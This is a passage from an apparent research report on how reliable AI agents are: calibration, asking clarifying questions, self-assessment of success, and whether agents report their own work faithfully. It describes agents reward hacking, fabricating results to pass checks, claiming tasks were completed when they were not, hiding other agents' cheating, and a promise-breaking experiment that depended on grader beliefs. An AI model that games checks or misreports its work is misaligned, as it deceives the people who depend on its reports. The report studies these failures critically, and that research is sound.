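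The other number, p, is also hard to estimate at this level. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 deletions, a company would need to check about 3,000 and find no mistakes.

### Training that rewards looking finished

Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and if the score is high, training makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training reinforces both.

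Smyth and colleagues describe how training could lead agents to make false claims. On easy tasks, an agent that claims to have finished has usually done so, so training does not separate the claim from the work. On long or tedious tasks, doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. Developers also often give one score to a whole run, so if the run ends well, training reinforces any step the agent made up. An agent may even score lower for admitting gaps in its work than for hiding them. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether this causes overclaiming. They do cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but its later models still overclaimed in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

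*Tmax* (2026), a project that trains agents to work in a computer's command line, gives an example of such a guess. One task was to sort financial documents. The agent searched for the original files and found nothing. It noted that it couldn't do the task properly without them, and that the test probably checked only the final state of the folders. It then decided to create that state by hand, because "I know what the correct classification and amounts should be". The run scored 0, but in a real accounts department the same action would have left made-up figures in the correct folders. *Tmax* reports only two clear cases of cheating, found in what it calls a light check, so the example is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

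Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is the most detailed complaint about such behavior in everyday use. It draws on months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt once had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors showing this, but the agent reported the task done. When he found the machines unusable and asked, the agent readily explained that the script had failed. He writes that he virtually never sees an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

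Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He guesses that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. He says his own use makes the problem more visible, because he gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time. The essay is one expert's observation of two models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would shrink greatly within a year.

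Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested part of this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to know whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Telling the model what the grader rewards wouldn't work well, since it might recognize the statement as a test. So they trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

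Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task. The researchers ran the experiment on an early and a late version of o3, saved during its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
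| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on which documents it had read. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed a similar pattern. The team also tracked harmless grader preferences, such as for a style of quotation marks. The model became more sensitive to the grader over training there too, clearly on two of the four main coding tests and less consistently on the other two.

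These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The promise test also concerns a broken rule rather than an invented fact. But the experiment adds evidence to Greenblatt's guess that more reinforcement learning can make a model's conduct depend more on the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides similar evidence. It compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling with much more reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero exploited weaknesses in the scoring substantially more often on identical tasks.

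A post on the forum LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, argues that the behaviors Greenblatt lists look more like reflexes than attempts to win approval, because agents keep overselling even after a user makes clear that he hates it. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he attributes much of the behavior to a jumble of habits that did well in training. The difference matters to a company writing instructions for its agent, because saying that honest reports count as success might influence an agent that pursues approval but would do less to change a fixed habit. Greenblatt's own experience supports the habit explanation. He wrote checklists and then added a rule that the agent could stop only after declaring the checklist complete, but the agent sometimes declared this falsely.

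### What the agent was never told

Even with better scoring and training, agents would still make some confident errors. An agent can only doubt what it has some reason to doubt, and it often lacks the information that would give it a reason. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones, a mistake that can't be detected from the question and answer alone.

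A stale record can look exactly like a current one, so an agent may act on it without checking. Suppose a shipping agent works from a customer list that the company copies overnight, and a customer changes her address at nine in the morning. At ten the agent sends her parcel to the old address. A query to the live database would have prevented this.

Other facts aren't in any database. A company's written policy might call for a final notice when an invoice is 30 days late, while everyone in the accounts department knows that one large client closes its offices in August and pays in September. A new employee would hear about this from a colleague, but the agent follows the only rule it can find and sends the notice.

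Requests can be incomplete as well. A manager who writes "clear out the old test accounts" might mean accounts unused for a month or accounts from before last year's system change. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) observes that models often commit to one reading of such a request without asking. When the model has tools, the consequences are worse than a bad answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that a premature action may be irreversible.

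Calibration is less useful when an agent is missing context. Suppose a company has 5,000 customers, and 2% of them have a special price that exists only in a salesperson's email. Like Agent A in the earlier refund comparison, an agent that bills everyone the standard price and says it is 98% sure of each invoice is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. It will send wrong invoices to all 100 customers with a special price, and these are usually customers the company doesn't want to annoy.

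### How a guess becomes a record

An agent usually saves a conclusion without recording how sure it was. For example, an agent that is 90% sure two customer records belong to the same person might write "duplicate account" in its notes. The next day, it reads the note as an established fact and merges the records. A billing agent then sees one account and combines the two balances. If three agents each add an inference that is 90% likely to be right, and each inference depends on the one before, the final record has a 73% chance of being correct (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but nothing in the record shows this uncertainty.

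Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on one problem, then asked another agent to compare their approaches and merge them. One approach owed its good results to blatant cheating, but the merging agent didn't mention this in its summary. Greenblatt spent time tuning the combined version before he found out. When he finally asked about cheating, the merging agent pointed to it at once. He also found that agents he used as reviewers often accepted other agents' flattering write-ups of their own work, especially if he hadn't told the reviewers what kind of cheating to look for.

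Anthropic has acknowledged a related weakness in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote: the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a job. The user reads a single report and cannot see that some of its claims came from a subagent and were never checked.

### Fifty steps at 99%

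A common way to estimate an agent's chance of completing a long task without an error is to multiply together its chances of getting each step right. By this estimate, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without an error, and a 37% chance of completing 100. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is only 8%.

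The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that no mistake ever gets fixed. Changing either assumption changes the result a lot.

| Assumption about a 50-step task | Share of tasks that end without an error |
|---|---|
| Each step has an independent 1% risk, and the agent fixes nothing | 60% |
| The same risk, but the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors | 90% |
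| The same average risk, but all errors fall in one task out of ten, where each step fails 10% of the time | 90% |

The agent averages one error per 100 steps in both the first and last rows. If the errors cluster, as they do when an agent misreads one policy, nine tasks in ten have no errors and the tenth has about five.

Measurements from 2026 also count against the simple calculation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. If one step took a person a minute, a 16-hour task would have 960 steps. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected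 a mistake would finish about one such task in 15,000. To finish half of them, it would need to be right on more than 99.9% of steps or recover from many of its mistakes. METR's figure doesn't separate these explanations, but coding agents can be seen recovering from mistakes when they run a program, read the error message and try again.

That kind of recovery depends on feedback. A buggy program often crashes, but a payment to the wrong person still returns a confirmation. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a checkable result, so its horizons probably overstate how well agents recover in work where errors go unnoticed. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for most unsupervised work. The simple calculation underestimates how well agents do at programming, but it may be about right for a long run of database changes that nobody checks.

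### Can developers train agents to ask?

An agent can avoid many of these errors by asking a question before it acts, at least when someone knows the answer. In Anthropic's data, described earlier, its coding agent already stops to ask more often on complex tasks. But Li and colleagues found that instructions alone don't make models ask well. Their models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

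*LHAW* (2026) examines the same problem in longer tasks, where agents lacked some of the information they needed but could ask a simulated user for it. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of such trials. Across all models, it judged the questions too few or too shallow in 26% of such trials, and in 48% of those in which the agent failed the task. Although the simulated user was ready to reveal everything in the original instructions, the agents still did worse than they would have with complete instructions from the start.

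Training helps a model ask instead of guessing. Li and colleagues reward a model separately for knowing when to ask and for asking good questions. For the first, they give a bonus or a penalty depending on whether the request was ambiguous. For the second, they measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. A question is good if the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, but gets no reward if the probability stays at 20%.

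An agent from *CLEAT* (2026), trained with a similar aim, asked a question before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test called IN3. Across all instructions, vague and clear, it correctly judged whether a question was necessary 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. Some other methods asked about as often but judged much less accurately, so a high rate of questions does not by itself show that an agent asks sensibly.

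What would this cost a company? The act-or-stop rule changes once asking is an option. Suppose a question costs a, for the employee's time and the delay, and always brings the right answer. Asking then yields G − a. It beats acting on a guess when

(1 − p)(G + L) > a.

If asking a question costs $2, the agent in the deletion example should ask unless it is more than 99.96% sure. For a small change that gains $5 if right and loses $5 if wrong, it should ask whenever its confidence is below 80%. Under the act-or-stop rule alone, it would go ahead at anything above 50%. An agent that can ask cheaply should therefore be much more cautious about acting on a guess than one that can only act or stop.

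However, answering an agent's questions can take a lot of staff time when it handles many requests. If a company gives its agent 10,000 instructions a day and 1,000 of them are vague, an agent with CLEAT's rate would ask about 856 of those and guess on the other 144. If it also asked needlessly about 15% of the 9,000 clear ones (an invented figure), that would add 1,350 questions. At two minutes each, the 2,206 questions would take about 74 hours of staff time a day, the work of nine full-time employees, and more than half of that time would go to needless questions.

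Much of this research also relies on simulated users, who reply at once and never lose patience. The manager with the old test accounts may take a day to reply, or may never have decided which accounts count as old. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, at least considers whether users can answer an agent's questions, and trains a model to take this into account.

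## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

An agent can ask for help at the right moment only if it can tell which of its actions are likely to fail. A company that wants to check only the riskiest work needs the same information. The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own estimate of its chances of success.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on programming tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automatic tests determined which attempts succeeded.

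For each attempt, the chance of success was estimated by separate agents running on the same model, not by the agent that did the work. They could read files but not run the tests. One saw only the task and the existing code. Another followed the attempt and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. A third reviewed the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. A fourth also saw the patch, but was told to look for bugs before giving a figure.

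| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks actually solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, the models predicted 2 to 3.5 times as many successes as there were. If the overestimate were consistent, a company could correct for it by lowering every estimate. That would help only if failed patches got lower estimates than working ones.

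### Two measures and a worked case

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It equals 1 minus the calibration score used for the two refund agents earlier. As a formula,

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) × |s_k − c_k|,

where n_k of the n estimates fall in bin k, s_k is the success rate in that bin and c_k is the average confidence. Zero is perfect.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same as the earlier discrimination score, which counts correctly ranked pairs.

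Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 35 work, and gives only two different confidence figures.

| Stated confidence | Patches | Patches that work | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 75% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50, which is very poor. To calculate the AUROC, each of the 35 working patches is paired with each of the 65 failing ones, giving 2,275 pairs. The working patch has the higher figure in 700 pairs (20 × 35), and 1,125 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (700 + 562.5)/2,275, or about 0.55.

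Now the company checks how often the patches at each confidence level were correct, and replaces 95% with 40% and 75% with 30%. The ECE falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.55 because the patches are still ranked in the same order. If the company accepted only patches rated above 70%, it would have accepted all 100 before the change and would accept none now. If it lowered the threshold to accept patches rated 40% or higher, it would accept 50, of which 30 are broken.

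Agent A in the refund comparison was the extreme case, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns about.

GPT's results in the coding study closely resemble the worked case. Its ordinary reviews had an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual outcomes, reduced it to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, and rescaling can't raise it if the estimates stay in the same order.

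### Weak ranking and uninformative doubt

None of the three models ranked its own work well.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a patch looks plausible. In one task, the agent that saw only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, a setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

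The pattern appeared in all three models, but the samples are too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after ordinary review. Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Given these data, these reviews could rank patches no better than chance, or moderately well. The overconfidence is much better established, since gaps of 34 to 55 points are too large for sampling error to explain.

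Confidence estimates made during the work barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups never differed by more than 5 points. Claude's confidence dropped a little more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). An alarm triggered by falling confidence would therefore interrupt successful runs about as often as failing ones. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that early confidence is a poor predictor of how a long task will end. Halfway through, average confidence in its tests was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded.

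Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before starting work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, so the problem isn't simply that models favor their own work.

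All of these tasks were in programming, and newer models have since replaced all three. Agents are overconfident outside coding too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five of its agent benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Good calibration outside agent work is a poor guide to calibration within it. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.14 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which doesn't involve agent runs, but 0.37 when it reviewed finished patches. Part of the difference may come from how hard the coding tasks were, since the model got about 75% of the *ConfidenceBench* questions right.

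### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

The bug-finding instruction was the easiest improvement to make in the study. It reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

One failed patch was supposed to make a library website return a new book identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after tracing the data further and noticing that a later function would drop the identifier from the output.

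This example shows the instruction at its best. A reviewer told to look for faults may simply lower its estimates for every patch, and that alone reduces ECE when most patches fail. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell on working and broken patches. GPT's fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so it had only lowered its estimates overall. Gemini's fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models seem to have found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

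Suppose a company accepts every patch that gets an estimate of 70% or more and has a programmer check the rest. Across the three models, 72% of broken patches reached that level under ordinary review and 45% under bug-finding review. The table applies these pooled rates to 100 tasks with 65 failures, which matches GPT's failure rate. The study does not report the resulting figures.

| | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
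|---|---|---|
| Broken patches | 65 | 65 |
| Share that reach 70% | 72% | 45% |
| **Broken patches accepted** | **about 47** | **about 29** |
| Lowest possible share of accepted patches that are broken | 57% | 45% |

The last row assumes that the rule also accepts all 35 working patches. If it rejects some of them, the share of accepted patches that are broken is higher. GPT's rates may differ from the pooled rates, which include Gemini's many estimates close to 100%.

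Bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review. For every 100 patches, the company would spend another $29 and stop about 18 more broken ones, at about $1.60 each, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. But the estimates for working patches fell as well, so the programmer would probably have more good patches to check, and 29 broken patches would still go through unchecked.

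### Reading the whole run

The long process that leads to a model's answer may contain better evidence of whether it is wrong than the single confidence number it states at the end. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) proposed a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration that uses this evidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu work at Salesforce, which sells agents to companies.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. When the refund agent invents an order number, it may give each digit a fairly low probability, because several other digits were also plausible. Its message to the customer will still sound certain. Averaging the probabilities over the whole run could also hide the few low ones among thousands of predictable tokens.

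The method works in three steps.

1. It records the probability of every token that the agent wrote, at every step of the run.
2. It condenses these into 48 features. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and some how unstable it is within a step. Others describe the beginning and end of the run, or its length and structure.
3. It combines the features into one score, σ(w·x + b). Here x is the list of features, w holds a learned weight for each one, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

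The weights come from past runs whose outcomes are known. Because the model is simple, it needs few such runs. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, it had lower error than neural networks trained on the same data, and its results varied much less.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu tried the method on eight benchmarks, with older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The table shows scores for SimpleQA (simple factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. The scores are for the version of the method that keeps only the most useful features.

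| | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are improvements in ranking, which rescaling could not have produced. When the researchers rescaled the token confidence of the agent's last step, ECE on GPQA fell from 0.424 to 0.139 but AUROC stayed at about 0.61. The tiny ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks, because the ranking hardly improved and a scorer can get most of the way to a low ECE on a very hard exam by giving every run a low score.

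The method's main weakness is that its scores can be poorly calibrated when the work changes. A scorer trained on SimpleQA did well on another set of factual questions, but on GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a scorer trained on GPQA itself. Another, trained on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC there was 0.645, the same as for a scorer trained directly on that test, so it was equally good at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct, even though its scores didn't match the actual rate of correct answers. A company with this problem could rescale the scores using a sample of its own results.

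The researchers also trained a general scorer on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. Its ECE of 0.118 was the best of any method they compared. Its AUROC was 0.647, below the 0.686 of a scorer trained directly on GAIA. An AUROC of 0.647 means that, given one failed run and one successful run, the scorer rates the failed run as more likely to have succeeded about 35% of the time.

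A company also can't use the method on agents that run on the many commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. Most of the eight benchmarks ask questions that have a right answer, while a business agent often changes records. The features have not been tested on errors such as a wrong refund.

### Training on how the task ends

The other approach is to improve the agent's stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026), of the software company SAP, trained an agent to give, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed.

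In the live version of the training, the agent attempts each task six times. Every attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and that result becomes the label for each of its steps. If the agent stated confidence c at a step, it earns a reward of

1 − (c − Y)².

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it states a chance of c, its average reward for the prediction is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. With a 20% chance of success, an agent that states 20% gets 0.84 on average, while one that states 90% gets 0.35. The agent also gets a reward for completing the task, so it can't do well just by failing and predicting that it will fail.

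The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, in three simulated settings: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). Hathidara first trained the model on recordings of past attempts. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on the household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop.

Much of this improvement arises because successful and failed attempts differ in length, so the step number alone is a strong clue to the outcome. A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained confidence everywhere except in the shop. Some signal remained after Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length.

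Live training on the household tasks lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Here too, Hathidara credits much of the drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Ranking also improved somewhat. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and 56% to 66% did afterward. The agent solved about as many tasks as before.

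The study's most useful comparison distinguishes hard tasks from bad attempts. Suppose two copies of the refund agent handle the kettle case, and one searches the database while the other invents an order number. The company needs the agent to report lower confidence when it has invented the number. An agent that has only learned that refunds without an order number often fail will give both attempts the same low confidence score. That score can still help, because the company can send such cases to a person from the start.

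On the household tasks, training improved only the ability to recognize hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and no version of the reward met the standard Hathidara had set in advance. In the text games, the trained agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full game. Hathidara couldn't establish whether the new reward had caused the early improvement. The live shop test was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts with or without training.

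### Are newer models better?

Results for models released since mid-2026 are mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had agents answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. When it gave a confidence of at least 90%, its average confidence was 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right.

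The difference matters more when the folder also contains irrelevant documents. Based on the published counts, a person who checked every answer with a confidence below 90% would check 5 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and catch 4 of its 26 wrong ones. With Fable 5, the person would check 37 answers and catch 14 of the 23 wrong ones that came with a confidence figure. Fable 5's confidence figures were therefore far more useful for finding errors, though a third of its answers would need checking.

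Sánchez, who works at the AI company Toryx, found that his automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Under provisional corrected scoring, the share of wrong answers that had a confidence of 80% or more fell from 72% to about 50% across six models. The exact counts above could change in the same way.

Smaller models are generally worse at telling when they are likely to be wrong. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. But a model's size and price don't guarantee good judgment. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol how likely it was that other models' runs had succeeded. On office-style workflows with many tool calls, where 39% of runs succeeded, its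 ECE was 0.58 and its AUROC was 0.50, which means it distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance. These are judgments of other models' work, so they don't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol would judge its own.

King and colleagues improved these judgments by having a model break the claim "the agent did its task" into smaller claims and attach evidence from the run to each one. The model then scores each claim separately and multiplies the scores. In the kettle case, the claims might be that the order belongs to this customer (30%), that the amount is right (95%) and that the payment went through (98%). The product is 28%, low enough that the refund would not be counted as a success.

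With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's ECE on the office workflows fell to 0.24, and its AUROC rose to 0.67. But the ranking did not always improve. When the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B judged coding runs by Claude Opus 4.7, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.11, but AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54. Multiplying the probabilities may explain part of this, because it lowers every estimate, so six claims at 90% each give 53% even if all six are correct.

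The list of claims can help a reviewer even when the final number is poor. In the kettle case, a reviewer who saw the 30% would go straight to the order number, whereas with a single low score for the whole refund they would have to search the entire run for the mistake.

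## Can an agent's report of its own work be trusted?

An agent usually finishes a job with a short message about what it did. Employees often rely on that message to decide whether the work is done, because few of them read the log of the agent's tool calls. Describing past actions should be easier for an agent than predicting success, because its tool calls and their results are normally in the text it works from. But the refund agent in the kettle example told the customer that her money was on the way, although the payment confirmation showed someone else's name.

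### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether agents describe their work accurately on long tasks that they are able to complete. Each of its five tasks gives the agent a set of files to review:

- a software team's backlog, which it has to turn into a planning brief
- a collection of mathematical proofs
- the code of a billing service, which needs a security audit
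- the configuration of a company's cloud infrastructure
- a payments service that may or may not be ready for release

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files always fit within the amount of text a model could process at once. The instructions did not pressure the agent to cheat and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

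A program then worked out from the log which files each agent had touched. A file counts as touched if a tool call showed the agent at least one line that appears in no other file of the task. The line can come from search results or from a subagent's reading, but seeing only the file's name doesn't count. This standard is lenient, since a 500-line file can count as touched after the agent reads a single line.

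Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups.

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim: states that the agent read files in full when it had not touched at least one of them | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission: makes no such claim but doesn't disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
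| Admission: discloses that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading, which makes 80.4% of the incomplete runs misleading. The mix varied a lot between models.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs with an overclaim | Incomplete runs with an omission | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 59% |
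| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 96% |

Grok-4.6 looks like the most honest model if only explicit false statements count, but it did not mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. The instructions asked how the agent had scoped its review, so omitting the gap also left a direct question unanswered.

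A person reading one of these reports wouldn't know whether the review was complete. At least 53% of the claims of a complete review were false, because 409 were overclaims and at most 366 came from runs that touched every file. Even a true claim could come from a run that skimmed, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

### Delegation and missed defects

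Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the reading among subagents helps. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the agent had to use subagents in half of the runs and work alone in the other half. Agents were more likely to touch every file when they had to delegate. Among the incomplete reviews, however, misleading reports were more common with subagents for the Claude models and close to 100% in both conditions for the GPT models.

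The increase for Claude could have happened without delegation making it less honest. If delegation mainly turned honestly reported partial reviews into complete ones, misleading reports would make up a larger share of the incomplete reviews that remained. Explicit overclaims became less common overall. But companies can't rely on delegation to fix reporting, because agents didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of incomplete delegated reviews, depending on the model.

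The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task, such as one that an agent could find only by connecting evidence from several files.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Runs in which agents overstated their work missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file, mainly because the agents hadn't read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen every relevant line, but only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but readers of their reports knew that someone still had to check the rest.

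These percentages come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues built large collections of files with nested folders because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model. All five tasks involve reviewing, so the results may not apply to an agent that fails at another kind of work, such as issuing a refund.

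Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each report as an overclaim, an omission or an admission, based on the report and a list of the untouched files. Its errors could put runs in the wrong group, but couldn't change the finding that two thirds of the reviews were incomplete, because measuring coverage requires no judgment.

### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies a case closer to the refund agent. It uses 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Software checks whether the company's records end up in the correct state. The paper counts a run as a false success if it fails this check but the agent claims in its last message to have completed the action.

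False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act and check the result. An agent is less likely to end by claiming that a phone works if the customer can see that it doesn't. Advani cautions that a single setting of this kind can't prove that the customer's checks caused the difference.

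Pattern matching on phrases such as "has been processed" identified the false claims, and its results matched human labels for 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. False claims appeared in 13% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably prevent them, since the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on tau2-bench, at 79%.

### Reports from real coding work

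Simulated customers and planted defects give researchers control over a test, but they don't show how agents report ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 reports. One researcher compared each report with the log, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). Of these, 62 had one such claim and 57 had three or more.

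To find out what such claims look like, the team studied a separate set of 339 claims where a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent changed one form and reported the whole task done, but other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
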